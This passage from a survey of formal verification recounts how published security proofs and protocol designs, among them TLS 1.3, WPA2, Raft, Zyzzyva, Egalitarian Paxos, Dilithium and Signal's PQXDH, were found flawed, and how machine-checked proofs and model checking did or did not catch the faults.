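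The modelling took about three months. Tamarin could not prove the main theorems unaided, so the researchers had to supply many intermediate lemmas. One automatically generated proof was almost a million lines long, and a proof could use 100 GB of memory. To make errors in the model easier to find, they published a copy of the standard annotated with how they had modelled each passage and what they had omitted.

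They found one unwelcome behavior. A server may ask for a client's certificate, silently reject it, and carry on, while the client assumes that the server has authenticated it. For example, if a server stores data from authenticated clients in a secure database and everything else in an insecure log, the mistaken client may send sensitive data to the log. The working group decided not to change the protocol and left applications to deal with the problem. The behavior violates none of the required security properties, so a developer who reads only the list of proved properties could easily miss it.

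### Selfie and the missing assumption about roles

The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018. The following spring, Drucker and Gueron's *Selfie* described an attack on connections that use a pre-shared key, a secret that two parties have agreed on outside TLS. The key replaces certificates, on the reasoning that whoever knows it must be the other party. The attack applies when each party can act as either client or server with the same key.

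1. A, as client, sends B an opening message that names the key and contains a code computed with it.
2. The attacker intercepts this message and sends it back to A.
3. A, now acting as server, recognizes the key and finds the code correct. It replies with its nonce and a valid Finished message.
4. The attacker returns this reply to the client side of A, which accepts it as B's.

After the attacker relays the last message, A has an authenticated connection to itself but believes it is talking to B. The attacker does not know the key and cannot read the traffic. The harm depends on the application. For instance, if A tries to send B a backup and then deletes its own copy, no copy may be left.

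Drucker and Gueron say that authentication with these keys assumes the key "is not shared with others". That is true in the attack, since only A and B have the key. The proofs needed the stronger assumption that each key belongs to one client and one server that never exchange roles. A's server side would then not know the key and would reject the returned message. TLS does not enforce this rule, because its messages do not have to identify the client and the server. This was a model error, because the theorems held for keys used in fixed roles but did not cover many real networks, where any node can open a connection to any other.

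According to *Searching for Selfie in TLS 1.3 with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer* (2021), Drucker and Gueron found the Selfie attack by identifying a gap in the proofs. Paper and machine proofs both preceded the attack, and careful readers exposed what both had assumed. In *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019), Kobeissi replied to the suggestion that verification should have caught it. In an email about that article, *selfie attack* (2019), he called the omission "not particularly surprising" because the models had been aimed at other, much more damaging attacks. He is right that those attacks are more damaging, but the analyses set out to prove mutual authentication, among other properties, so users had reason to expect them to cover this case too.

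The IETF has since standardized a way to derive separate keys from a pre-shared key. If an application includes both parties' names and roles in the derivation, a message that returns to its sender fails the check. The security appendix of the TLS 1.3 standard also contained an error in its explanation of how a pre-shared key is tied to the current handshake and to the session that created it. Ferreira (2026) reported the error in March 2026, and the IETF confirmed it. Four months later, the IETF replaced the 2018 text with *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026).

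Each addition to TLS raises the question of whether the protocol is still secure. Several early proposals for hiding the name of the website a user visits were broken, and in 2022 researchers used ProVerif to show that the surviving design preserves the security of TLS 1.3. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Willems, Brighindi and colleagues (2026) use ProVerif to support their case against a recent proposal to have a server prove, during the handshake, what software it is running. They also cite vulnerabilities in deployed systems that do this.

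### WPA2 and the reinstalled key

In 2005 He, Sundararajan and colleagues published a paper proof for both TLS and IEEE 802.11i, the standard behind WPA2. They wrote it in a logic designed for combining proofs of separate protocols. WPA2 centers on a four-way handshake between a client and an access point that already share a master key. Home networks derive this key from the Wi-Fi password.

1. The access point sends a nonce.
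2. The client sends its own nonce and an authentication code. Both sides can now derive a session key from the master key, the nonces and their hardware addresses.
3. The access point confirms the session key and sends a group key for broadcast traffic.
4. The client acknowledges this and installs the session key, which means that it starts encrypting data with it.

The proof for Wi-Fi's WPA2 four-way handshake showed that the two sides authenticate each other and that nobody else learns the session key. In 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens published an attack that works without contradicting either result. The attacker makes a device reinstall a key it is already using, which resets the key's packet counter and can allow traffic to be decrypted.

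WPA2 encrypts each packet by taking its exclusive-or with a keystream computed from the session key and a packet counter. The counter must never repeat under the same key. Vanhoef and Piessens placed themselves between the client and the access point and blocked message 4. The access point received no acknowledgement, so it sent message 3 again. The client accepted the repeat, as the standard allowed, and installed the same session key a second time, which reset its packet counter. Its next packets therefore used the same keystream as earlier ones.

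If two packets C = P ⊕ K and C′ = P′ ⊕ K are encrypted with the same keystream K, then C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′, so an attacker who knows or can guess P can compute P′. Some versions of Linux and Android were more vulnerable because they erased the session key from memory after installing it. The repeated message then made them install a key of all zeros, and anybody nearby could decrypt their traffic.

Vanhoef noticed the problem 12 years after the paper proof, while rereading the code of the OpenBSD operating system for another paper. He wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice. Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that earlier proofs had not modelled key installation at all. Even a model that included it would not have revealed the danger if it assumed perfect encryption, because encrypting twice with the same counter does no harm in such a model. The error was in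 the model, so mechanizing the 2005 proof as written would have confirmed the proof without revealing the attack.

Refusing to reinstall a key already in use was not a sufficient repair. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens got around the official fix for group keys by combining handshake messages with messages that wake a device from sleep. In 2020 Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger analysed WPA2 in Tamarin, knowing from the earlier attacks what their model had to contain. They modelled the counters, the retransmissions, the group-key handshake and sleep mode, and let the attacker exploit any repeated counter. Their model reproduced the key-reinstallation attacks, and they proved that the patched protocol resists them.

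A Bluetooth protocol was also broken after it had been proved secure. In this protocol, two devices agree on a key by exchanging points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs (x, y) that follow a special rule of addition. Each device multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number to obtain the key. Both devices then display a six-digit code computed from the x-coordinates and two nonces, and the owner checks that the codes match. Lindell published a security proof in 2009, and Koblitz and Menezes describe how Biham and Neumann broke the protocol in 2018.

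The attacker changes the y-coordinate of both points to 0 while the devices exchange them. The codes still match because they do not depend on y. Adding a point (x, 0) to itself gives the zero of the addition rule, so any even multiple of it is also zero. If both secret numbers are even, which happens a quarter of the time, both devices compute the key 0. Lindell's earlier paper proof missed this attack because of another model error. The proof treated points as indivisible objects and computed the code from whole points, so in its version of the protocol the owner would almost certainly have seen two different codes.

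### Verified TLS code in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have also continued to verify TLS code itself. Verified cryptographic routines already run in Firefox and other widely used software. Bhargavan thinks verifying all of OpenSSL would take too much effort, because each component would need many student-years, with 90% of that time spent proving that C and assembly code uses memory safely.

His team at the company Cryspen instead wrote Bert13, a small TLS 1.3 implementation in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. They used ProVerif to prove the protocol secure and the proof assistant SSProve for the derivation of keys. They used F\*, a programming language for writing verified code, for properties such as correct message parsing and the absence of crashes. Rust's type system keeps the stages of the handshake in order.

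In *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026), the security firm Symbolic Software, where Kobeissi works, disputes how much assurance this gives. It reports that the published code, Bertie, never checks whether a certificate comes from a trusted authority, is still valid, or names the right website. Bertie takes the public key from whatever certificate arrives and checks only that the server can sign with that key. An attacker can therefore use a homemade certificate to pose as any website. The firm also found that a single malformed message could crash the program, in code that passes keys to the cryptographic library. Perhaps the proofs about crashes did not cover that code.

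A proof of the handshake has to assume that the client knows which public key belongs to the server. The certificate check is meant to establish this, so its absence is a gap in the implementation and does not refute the proof. Symbolic Software goes too far in calling the project "verification theatre", because the proofs still rule out flaws like the triple handshake for clients that do know the right key. But its warning to users is justified, since anybody who deploys Bertie as it stands has no protection against an impostor.

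Cryspen's library libcrux has faults of its own, and two others were in the code that connects it to an ordinary TLS program. That code expected each of the two numbers in a common type of signature to be exactly 32 bytes long. The standard encoding adds a zero byte to about half of all such numbers, so the code rejected about three quarters of valid signatures, those in which at least one number had the extra byte. It also dropped the tag that protects TLS 1.2 data against tampering, which made connections fail. Basic testing against other software would have caught both faults.

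Symbolic Software writes that Cryspen closed its proposed fixes, blocked it from submitting more and called its disclosures irresponsible. Symbolic Software sells security audits, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute, but anyone can check the reported faults in the published code.

AI agents have sharply reduced the cost of verified TLS code. *A Verified TLS-1.3 Client and Server*, a chapter of the F\* language's tutorial, describes how agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote and verified a client and server in about two weeks, for about $3,000. Project Everest, an earlier research effort, had verified many components of TLS but never finished proving how the main handshake moves from one stage to the next. The agents' implementation covers a single common configuration without resumption and leaves certificate checks to OpenSSL. Reviewers don't have to read the implementation and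 proofs, which run to more than 130,000 lines, but they do have to judge a specification of a few thousand lines, which the agents also wrote.

The tutorial tested that specification in two ways. The client and server connected successfully to OpenSSL in both directions, and the agents proved that a client and server that have seen the same messages derive the same keys. This proof is a useful check for mistakes, but it assumes that no attacker has altered the messages. The tutorial states that it proves no cryptographic security properties. It shows that the code does what its specification requires, and the security of the protocol still depends on the separate analyses of TLS 1.3.

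## 2012 to 2025: Consensus protocols whose published arguments failed

A service that has to survive machine failures keeps copies of its data on several machines, called replicas. The replicas use a consensus protocol to agree on one numbered log of commands, and each carries out the commands in that order, which keeps the copies identical. Consensus protocols do much the same job as the agreement algorithms in aircraft computers, but they run over ordinary networks, where messages can arrive late or not at all.

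### What consensus requires

*Revisiting Fast Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Abraham, Gueta and colleagues, 2017) lists three requirements. Agreement means that two correct replicas never decide on different commands for the same position in the log. Validity means that correct replicas decide only on commands that a client requested. Liveness means that if a client submits a request and the network eventually delivers messages on time, the replicas eventually reach a decision. Losing agreement is usually worse than losing liveness, because a client may already have acted on a result that later disappears.

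Many protocols reach agreement by majority vote. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, and that member can send a new leader the group's earlier decisions.

Proofs of agreement, like seL4's proof, rely on invariants, which are facts that every step must preserve, such as "no replica votes twice in the same round". Often a statement that is always true is too weak to prove step by step, because it doesn't constrain the state before a step enough to show that it still holds afterward. The author then has to find a stronger statement that implies it.

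### Chord's seven invariants

Chord is a lookup protocol, not a consensus protocol, but the argument for its correctness also relied on invariants. It lets machines find data without a central directory. Each machine has a number computed from its network address and keeps pointers to the machines with the next higher numbers, so the machines form a ring. Machines can join, leave or fail at any time, and the others repair their pointers.

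The papers that introduced Chord in 2001 claimed "provable correctness" for it, and a companion paper listed seven invariants. One of the 2001 papers won an award in 2011 for its lasting influence. In 2012 Pamela Zave of AT&T wrote a small model of Chord in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches all systems up to a chosen size for one that breaks a stated property. She found that none of the seven properties always held, even under the original papers' own assumptions (Zave 2016, *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces*). Four of them are essential: there must be a ring, there must be only one, its machines must be in numerical order, and every machine outside it must be able to reach it. If any of these fails, the protocol cannot repair the damage, and some machines can never reach some others again.

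Critics told Zave that the flaws were either so obvious that every programmer fixed them or too unlikely to matter. She answered that at least one published implementation still had some of them. She also cited reports that Chord systems were unreliable, but these are weak evidence because, by her own account, nobody knows the cause.

Zave later specified a corrected version that is as efficient as the original. She gave an informal proof for networks of any size and an automated Alloy proof for networks up to a fixed size. *It Takes a Village* (2025) notes that the invariant the correctness proof depends on resembles none of the seven. Patching the original argument would therefore probably not have been enough, and it needed to be replaced.

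### Raft's membership changes

Raft, published in 2014, is a consensus protocol designed to be easy to understand. Its servers elect a leader for a numbered term, and the leader copies new log entries to the others. An entry is final, or committed, once a majority of servers have it. A log entry called a configuration lists the servers. Each server uses the newest configuration in its log, even before that entry is committed.

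Diego Ongaro, one of Raft's two designers, described in his dissertation a simple way to change the set of servers in a cluster by adding or removing one at a time. Any majority of the old set then overlaps with any majority of the new set. In 2015 two students at Carnegie Mellon University found that this overlap is not enough to keep the cluster safe. *Specifying and proving cluster membership for the Raft distributed consensus algorithm* (Amos and Zhang, 2015) gives the following run, which begins with four servers, S1 to S4, and S1 as leader.

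1. S1 starts to add S5. It writes the configuration {S1, S2, S3, S4, S5} to its own log and to S5's, and then loses contact.
2. S2 becomes leader with votes from S2, S3 and S4.
3. S2 starts to remove S1. It writes {S2, S3, S4} to its own log and to S3's. Two of three servers are a majority, so S2 treats the entry as committed.
4. S1 comes back and stands for election. Under its five-server configuration it needs three votes, and it gets them from S1, S4 and S5, which have never heard of S2's entry.
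5. S1 copies its own configuration to all the others and overwrites the committed one.

Each new set differs from the original by one server, but the two new sets differ from each other by two. Their respective majorities, {S2, S3} and {S1, S4, S5}, have no server in common.

Amos and Zhang's own report contains the same mistake. A few pages before the run, they give a hand proof that Raft never has two leaders in one term. Their third lemma is that any majority of n − 1 servers overlaps with any majority of n + 1. They add the two majorities and get at least n + 2 votes, one more than there are servers. That is right when n is odd, but when n is even the two majorities can total only n + 1 votes, so they need not overlap. The three-server and five-server configurations in the run are the case n = 4.

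The fault can lose data permanently, but only if the cluster starts with an even number of servers, two configuration changes compete, and the leader changes in between. Ongaro's fix requires a new leader to commit an entry from its own term before it changes the configuration. The more complicated method in the original 2014 paper, which requires majorities of both the old and new sets of servers, did not have the fault.

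Also in 2015, researchers at the University of Washington published Verdi, a system for building verified distributed programs in Coq. They used it to produce a machine-checked implementation of Raft's core. They proved that clients see the group of servers as a single machine that executes one command at a time, a property called linearizability. The proof covers only a fixed set of servers, so it did not contain the membership error and could not have revealed it.

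### Zyzzyva and FaB

Raft assumes that a faulty server stops. Zyzzyva is meant to tolerate Byzantine replicas, which may send false messages, as long as they make up less than a third of the group. It won a best-paper award in 2007. Ten years later, Abraham and colleagues showed that one Byzantine replica among four can break agreement. Several designers of Zyzzyva and of an earlier protocol, FaB, contributed to their note.

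In Zyzzyva, a command is final if all four replicas send the client the same answer. If only three do, the client combines their signed answers into a certificate and sends it to the replicas, and the command is final once three of them acknowledge it. If progress stalls, the replicas start a new view with a new leader, which asks three replicas for their logs and certificates. The leader adopts the log in a certificate if it receives one, and otherwise a log that two replicas report.

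In the attack, replica R1 is the liar, and two clients have requested commands a and b.

| View | Leader | What happens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 | R1 proposes a to R2 and R3 but b to R4. One client gets three answers for a and makes a certificate, which reaches only R1. | No decision |
| 2 | R2 | R2 hears from R1, R4 and itself. R4 reports b and R1 falsely reports b too, so R2 proposes b. All four replicas answer. | b is first in the log |
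| 3 | R3 | R3 hears from R1, R4 and itself. R3 and R4 report b, but R1 sends the old certificate for a. R3 prefers the certificate and proposes a. | The replicas undo b, and a is first in the log |

The certificate dates from view 1 and the decision for b from view 2, so the new leader should have preferred b. In earlier protocols, the new leader adopts the value with the highest view number. Zyzzyva's leader instead preferred certificates to plain reports, and longer certificates to shorter ones. Abraham and colleagues give a second attack that exploits the preference for length. Both preferences are harmless unless a leader sends conflicting proposals, which may be why the flaw went unnoticed for so long. At least one later system, UpRight, had adopted the same procedure for changing leaders.

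FaB, by contrast, can get stuck. A new leader may propose a value only if the reports it has gathered do not rule that value out. Suppose one honest replica sends a certificate for A, another honest replica reports B, and a dishonest replica also reports B. The two reports rule out A and the certificate rules out B, so the leader can propose nothing. FaB's designers had published a lemma that some value always remains, and Abraham and colleagues traced the fault to a mistake in the lemma's proof. They published repaired protocols a month later in *Revisiting Fast Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance: Thelma, Velma, and Zelma* (2018).

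### Egalitarian Paxos

Most consensus protocols send every command through one leader, which slows down clients far from it. Egalitarian Paxos, published in 2013, lets any replica put commands in order. For each command, the replicas agree on its dependencies, which are the conflicting commands that must run before it. If the replica handling a command seems to have failed, another takes over in a new numbered round, called a ballot. The new replica collects the latest votes from a majority and adopts the vote from the highest ballot.

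For Egalitarian Paxos to work correctly, a replica has to remember two numbers: the latest ballot it has joined and the latest one in which it voted. *On the correctness of Egalitarian Paxos* (Sutra, 2019) reports that the protocol's formal specification and published code store only one. When a replica joins a new ballot without voting, its old vote then appears to have been cast in that ballot.

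Sutra gives a 24-step run with three replicas in which two replicas reach different decisions. Replica p3 has proposed a command c1, and p1 has proposed a conflicting command c2. The table shows the ballot and dependencies that each replica has recorded for c2.

| What happens | p1 | p2 | p3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3 begins to take over c2 and records that it depends on c1. Its proposal reaches nobody. | No vote yet | No vote yet | 1, {c1} |
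| p2 takes over and hears only from p1, which knows of no dependencies. Both vote for the empty set. | 2, {} | 2, {} | 1, {c1} |
| p1 begins to take over. Only p3 joins the ballot, and nobody votes. | 2, {} | 2, {} | 3, {c1} |
| p1 tries again and hears from p3. The vote for {c1} now seems newer, so p1 adopts it and both vote for it. | 4, {c1} | 2, {} | 4, {c1} |
| p2 and p1 each conclude that a majority has voted with them. | Decides {c1} | Decides {} | 4, {c1} |

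p1 must now run c1 before c2, while p2 may run c2 first, so their copies of the data can diverge. With a second number, p3 would have reported that its vote came from ballot 1, and the vote from ballot 2 would have won.

The pseudocode in the 2013 paper seems to have the right rule, since it tells replicas to report the latest ballot they accepted, so the fault arose when the designers turned their description into a specification and code. *Making Democracy Work* (Ryabinin, Gotsman and Sutra, 2025) also criticizes the protocol's proofs for making claims without sufficient justification and without referring to the pseudocode. The proofs cover only a variant in which a replica chooses in advance which others to contact. The designers never proved the more robust version, which can contact everyone.

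Ryabinin and colleagues found a second fault, in the takeover procedure described in a designer's dissertation. In their example, four of nine replicas have failed. Of the remaining five, three have voted for one set of dependencies and two for another. The procedure needs five matching votes, but all five replicas have already voted, so it repeats forever.

Ryabinin and colleagues propose a corrected protocol, EPaxos\*. A replica that takes over a command first asks the other replicas whether any conflicting command could show that the original attempt never succeeded, and they can answer without committing to a vote. The proof of agreement and liveness is again a paper proof, though much more detailed than the original, and comes with a formal specification. More than 500 papers had cited the original EPaxos paper by then, and at least two later designs inherit the bugs because they use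 EPaxos unchanged as a component.

### Bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, studied what can still go wrong after a machine has checked an implementation. They reviewed and tested three research prototypes and found 16 bugs. The prototypes were the Verdi version of Raft; IronFleet, an implementation of the consensus protocol Paxos whose proof uses refinement, as seL4's does; and Chapar, a data store that offers a weaker guarantee than linearizability.

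| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0 | None |
| Layer between the verified code and the operating system | 11 | When Verdi's server saved its state, it erased the old copy before the new one was safe, so a crash could lose data. |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to execute the same request twice. |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success if the prover crashed. |

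Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for protocol bugs, so finding none is good evidence that the proofs had ruled them out. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer made servers crash or hang, which is serious in systems meant to stay available. Several came from wrong assumptions about the network. For example, Verdi's server worked correctly only if a single read delivered a whole request, and Chapar's servers only if no message was lost or duplicated. One crash happened in code generated from verified Coq, where a recursive function ran out of memory if a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover running out of memory.

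Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines to switch off the server's protection against duplicate requests. The program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not accept that this was a bug, because their definition of linearizability does not require each request to run only once. But many applications would rely on that property, and a repeated request could charge a customer twice for one order.

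IronFleet came with a 64-bit prover and 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed on startup. The build tool did not detect the crash and produced supposedly verified programs that no prover had checked, even when they contained the assertion "false". The core of the verifier, the part that reasons about proofs, was not at fault.

Fonseca and colleagues also sampled 555 bug reports from one year for four unverified systems. Only 12 were protocol bugs, though each system had at least one. The largest groups were in single-machine storage (230) and management tools (160). The researchers caution against comparing these totals with those of verified systems, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, the sample suggests that proving the protocol correct removes a small but dangerous fraction of the bugs in such a system.

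### Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework

Companies often modify a published protocol, and the original proof then no longer applies. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, which runs a tamper-proof ledger service, uses a substantially modified version of the Raft consensus protocol. In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) describe how they checked it without rewriting its 63,000 lines of C++ or attempting a full proof.

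The team wrote a specification in TLA+, a language for describing systems step by step, and used a model checker to search its states. To compare the specification with the running code, they recorded each message and change of role during tests, then used the checker to look for a run of the specification that matched the whole record. If no run matched, the code or the specification was wrong.

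This work uncovered six serious bugs in the consensus protocol. Five could break agreement or undo committed entries, and one could halt progress. Exhaustive model checking for 48 hours on a 128-core machine revealed one of the six. During a membership change, the code required a majority of the old and new sets of servers combined, instead of a majority of each. If the old set was {1, 2, 3} and the new one {3, 4, 5}, a candidate could win with votes from 3, 4 and 5 while 1 and 2 elected another candidate under the old configuration. The bug had done no harm, because operators happened to change one server at a time.

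Another bug was a missing check that the Raft paper explains in detail. The developers wrote a fix and merged it after it passed every test. Months later, after they had made the specification match the code more closely, a randomized search of the specification's states found that the fix itself could break agreement. In a third case, an existing test had been triggering a bug all along but did not check the property that failed. Comparing the recorded run with the specification exposed the bug.

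The comparison for the consensus protocol took about two engineer-months, much of it spent improving the model checker and working out whether the code or the specification was wrong. A second comparison, for the guarantees given to clients, took about one engineer-week. These figures exclude writing the original specifications, and the team started from Raft's existing TLA+ specification. Even so, the effort was tiny compared with the 20 person-years for seL4's proof. The assurance is also weaker, because the model checker could exhaustively search only small configurations and the comparison covers only the runs that somebody tested.

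A specification alone does not prevent such bugs. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* attributes bugs in Raft software to the step of turning a formal specification into production code. Antithesis sells testing, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the bugs in Microsoft's code support it.

### Did model checking find the faults first?

None of the faults in Chord, Raft, Zyzzyva or Egalitarian Paxos was found by attempting a full machine-checked proof. Zave argued for trying something easier first. In *How to Make Chord Correct* (2015), she writes that modelling the original protocol and checking its claims "was not difficult", but that refining the design and proving it correct was difficult. Developers at Amazon said her Chord result convinced them that formal methods could work on real distributed systems.

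The other protocols support her less clearly. Amos and Zhang used a model checker for simple cases of their Raft specification, but they found the membership bug by hand. Abraham and colleagues mention no tool in their note on Zyzzyva. *Twins* (2020) later reproduced the Zyzzyva violation by running two copies of one replica with different inputs to imitate a lying replica, but only by following the published attack. A small test can therefore reproduce the violation, but this doesn't show that an automatic search would have found it.

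Egalitarian Paxos is evidence against relying on model checkers. Its TLA+ specification contained the ballot error for about five years. The failing run needs only three replicas and two commands, but also four successive takeovers. Sutra reports that there were too many states to search in a reasonable time, so he wrote the run's 24 steps into the model by hand and used the checker to confirm that the protocol allowed them.

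Much of the benefit seems to come from writing the model rather than searching it. Howard and colleagues had tested their code for years, and were surprised that they first noticed many of its bugs while writing the specification and comparing it with the code. Often somebody suspected a piece of code, but the run was too long to work out on a whiteboard whether it led to a violation, so they used the model checker to find out. Zave's Alloy model was similarly useful when she wrote her general proof, because she could use it to check which theorems were likely to be true before she tried to prove them.

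## 2009 to 2026: Paper proofs rechecked by machine, and how often they are wrong

Researchers have redone several accepted cryptographic proofs in proof assistants, and most of these efforts turned up at least one mistake. In 2009, Zanella Béguelin and colleagues machine-checked two proofs for full-domain hash and found only one discrepancy, an uncounted hash request, but later cases were more serious.

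### A minor flaw behind CMAC

CMAC is a standardized authentication code. The sender computes a short tag from a message and a secret key, and the receiver recomputes the tag to detect tampering. CMAC is based on CBC-MAC, which encrypts the first message block with a block cipher. CBC-MAC then XORs the result with the next block, encrypts again, and repeats this through the last block, using the final output as the tag.

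CBC-MAC is safe only if all messages have the same number of blocks. If the lengths vary, an attacker who has the tag t for a message m and the tag t′ for a message m′ can XOR t into the first block of m′ and append the altered m′ to m. When the receiver reaches the altered block, the running value is t, which cancels out. The rest of the calculation is the same as for m′ alone, so t′ is a valid tag for the combined message, which the key's owner never tagged.

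Black and Rogaway repaired this in three designs. ECBC encrypts the final value again with a second key, or with a third if the message needed padding. FCBC saves an encryption by using those keys directly on the last block. XCBC replaces the extra encryption keys with masks. Iwata and Kurosawa's CMAC derives both masks from the first key, so users need only one key. The XCBC proof requires three independent keys, so it does not carry over to CMAC.

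Baritel-Ruet, Dupressoir and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Proof of CMAC and its Variants*, used EasyCrypt to prove four CBC-MAC variants secure. They first bounded the chance that two messages chosen before the key have the same CBC-MAC value. From this bound they derived the security of ECBC, then of FCBC, and finally of both XCBC and CMAC. They also found and corrected a minor flaw in Black and Rogaway's proof, which did not affect the bound. They credit the formalization with revealing the flaw, but don't say whether they noticed it themselves while formalizing the proof or EasyCrypt rejected it.

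The machine-checked theorem differs slightly from the paper theorem. Some of its intermediate bounds are better than the published ones, but EasyCrypt could not support all of Black and Rogaway's bounds. It also could not check the running time of the reductions. The 2009 work on full-domain hash had the same limitation.

### An error underneath a machine-checked proof

HPKE is an internet standard for encrypting a message to somebody's public key. In 2021 Alwen, Blanchet and colleagues published an analysis of it that relied partly on the automatic prover CryptoVerif. CryptoVerif takes the security of a protocol's components as axioms, some of which the researchers justified on paper.

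One axiom given to CryptoVerif was that authenticated key encapsulation, in which a sender uses its own secret key and the receiver's public key to deliver a fresh shared key, is secure among any number of users. The appendix of the 2021 paper derived this from security between two users.

Blanchet, Boutry and colleagues (*CV2EC*, 2024) wrote a program that translates CryptoVerif's axioms into EasyCrypt, where a person can prove them. While redoing a proof from the appendix of another paper, which Blanchet had also worked on, they found errors and told that paper's authors, who fixed the proof. The many-user property still held, and EasyCrypt has now checked it.

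CryptoVerif could not have caught these errors, because its input did not include the appendix. As with OCB2, the weak point was the connection between two arguments. The translation program is now part of that connection and has to reproduce CryptoVerif's rules exactly, such as the rule that the attacker may call each numbered copy of an operation only once.

### Dilithium's rejected signatures

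Dilithium is a signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, selected it in 2022 and standardized it in 2024 as ML-DSA. It uses a technique called Fiat-Shamir with aborts. In simplified form, the signer of a message M does the following.

1. Pick a random mask y and compute a commitment w from it.
2. Compute a challenge c = H(w, M), where H is a hash function.
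3. Compute the response z = y + c·s, where s is the secret key.
4. If z lies in a safe range, publish w and z as the signature. Otherwise discard the attempt and start again with a new y.

The last step prevents signatures from leaking the key. In a toy version with ordinary integers, s is −1, 0 or 1, c is between −2 and 2, and y is between −10 and 10. A response of 12 to the challenge c = 2 would reveal that s = 1. If the signer publishes only responses between −8 and 8, every response in that range is equally likely whatever s is, because exactly one y produces it. Dilithium needs about four or five attempts per signature.

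The security proof must show that seeing signatures does not help a forger. As with full-domain hash, the reduction must therefore produce signatures without the secret key. It first picks c and z, then computes the w that fits them and sets H(w, M) to c, which it may do because the proof treats H as a random oracle. This imitates accepted attempts very closely. The original proof ignored rejected attempts because the signer never publishes them.

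But a rejected attempt limits the values the hash function can take. In the toy version, let s = 1 and suppose the signer picks y = 10. Then z = 10 + c, which is in the safe range only if c = −2. If the signer rejected this attempt, H(w, M) must be −1, 0, 1 or 2. In the reduction's imitation, there was no rejected attempt, so H(w, M) is an ordinary random value and equals −2 one time in five. The proof had treated the two situations as the same, but an attacker who asks for the hash of that w could notice the difference.

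The attacker never sees a rejected w and would have to guess it. Suppose that no commitment has a probability above ε, and that the signer rejects an attempt with probability p. A signature then involves p/(1 − p) rejected attempts on average, and each rejected commitment takes any given value with probability at most ε/p. An attacker who obtains q_S signatures and q_H hash values therefore hits a rejected commitment with probability of at most about

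q_S · q_H · ε / (1 − p).

This is tiny if commitments are hard to guess, but a correct proof has to include it. The rough count also works only for an ordinary attacker, who asks for one hash value at a time. In the quantum model, an attacker can query H on a superposition of many inputs at once, so asking whether the attacker has queried a particular w no longer makes sense, and the proof needs a different argument.

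In 2023 Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues reported finding a gap while trying to formalize a version of a 2018 proof by Kiltz, Lyubashevsky and Schaffner, who confirmed the gap. Several other proofs for signature schemes like Dilithium had the same gap. The team saw no simple patch, so they wrote new proofs for ordinary and quantum attackers and calculated that Dilithium keeps its claimed level of security without any change to the scheme.

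They machine-checked only the proof against attackers without quantum computers. The proof against quantum attackers, who are the reason for using Dilithium, remained on paper. The problem could also be found without a proof assistant. In the same year, a paper by Devevey and colleagues that contains no machine-checked proof reported errors in all existing analyses of the technique.

### SPHINCS+ loses and regains its tight proof

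SPHINCS+, which NIST also standardized in 2024, builds signatures from hash functions alone. One of its components signs a digit between 0 and 15 with a chain of hashes. The signer hashes a secret value 15 times and publishes the result. To sign the digit d, the signer reveals the value after d hashes, and anyone can hash it 15 − d more times and compare the result with the published value. A forger can compute later values in a chain but not earlier ones, and a checksum over all the digits ensures that any forgery requires an earlier value in at least one chain.

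The designers published a tight proof in 2019. A year later Kudinov, Kiktenko and Fedorov pointed out a flaw in its argument about these chains. Nobody found an attack, but a looser proof would have guaranteed less security for the same parameters. In 2022 Hülsing, one of the designers, and Kudinov published a new tight proof. It guarantees four bits less security than the original proof claimed, because it loses a factor of 16, the length of a chain. It also explicitly assumes that an attacker cannot distinguish a value produced by hashing from a fresh random one.

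People found this flaw by reading and repaired it on paper. Barbosa, Dupressoir and colleagues machine-checked the 2022 proof afterwards, in 2024, by rebuilding it in EasyCrypt.

The flaw also affected XMSS, an older standardized scheme. The SPHINCS+ repair would have established too weak a form of security for XMSS, so largely the same team had to treat the message hash as a random oracle. They published a machine-checked proof of XMSS in 2023.

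### PQXDH and the meaning of a secure key

Signal introduced the PQXDH handshake in 2023 to protect recorded conversations from later decryption with a quantum computer. Bob stores several public keys on Signal's server so that Alice can write to him while he is offline. Some are for Diffie-Hellman key exchange, and another is for Kyber, a post-quantum scheme that lets Alice encapsulate a random secret so that only Bob can recover it. Both sides hash the Diffie-Hellman secrets and the encapsulated secret into a session key.

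Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues, including one of the protocol's designers, modelled PQXDH in ProVerif and CryptoVerif and found two weaknesses. The specification was new, and there was no accepted proof of the whole protocol to overturn.

Bob signs both kinds of public key with the same identity key, and the specification did not require the two kinds to be encoded differently. An attacker might therefore pass off a signed key of one kind as a key of the other. The app does encode the two kinds differently.

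The second weakness lets the theft of one post-quantum key affect sessions that seem to use another.

1. The attacker has stolen the secret half of Bob's key K1 and gives K1 to Alice.
2. Alice encapsulates a secret for K1. The attacker opens it and encapsulates the same secret for K2, a different key of Bob's that nobody has stolen.
3. Bob opens the result with K2. He and Alice compute the same session key, although they used different post-quantum keys.

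Bob believes that K2 protects the conversation, but the attacker already knows the encapsulated secret and can read the messages once it can also break Diffie-Hellman. An encapsulation scheme can meet the usual definition of security and still allow step 2. Kyber prevents step 2 by hashing the public key into the shared secret.

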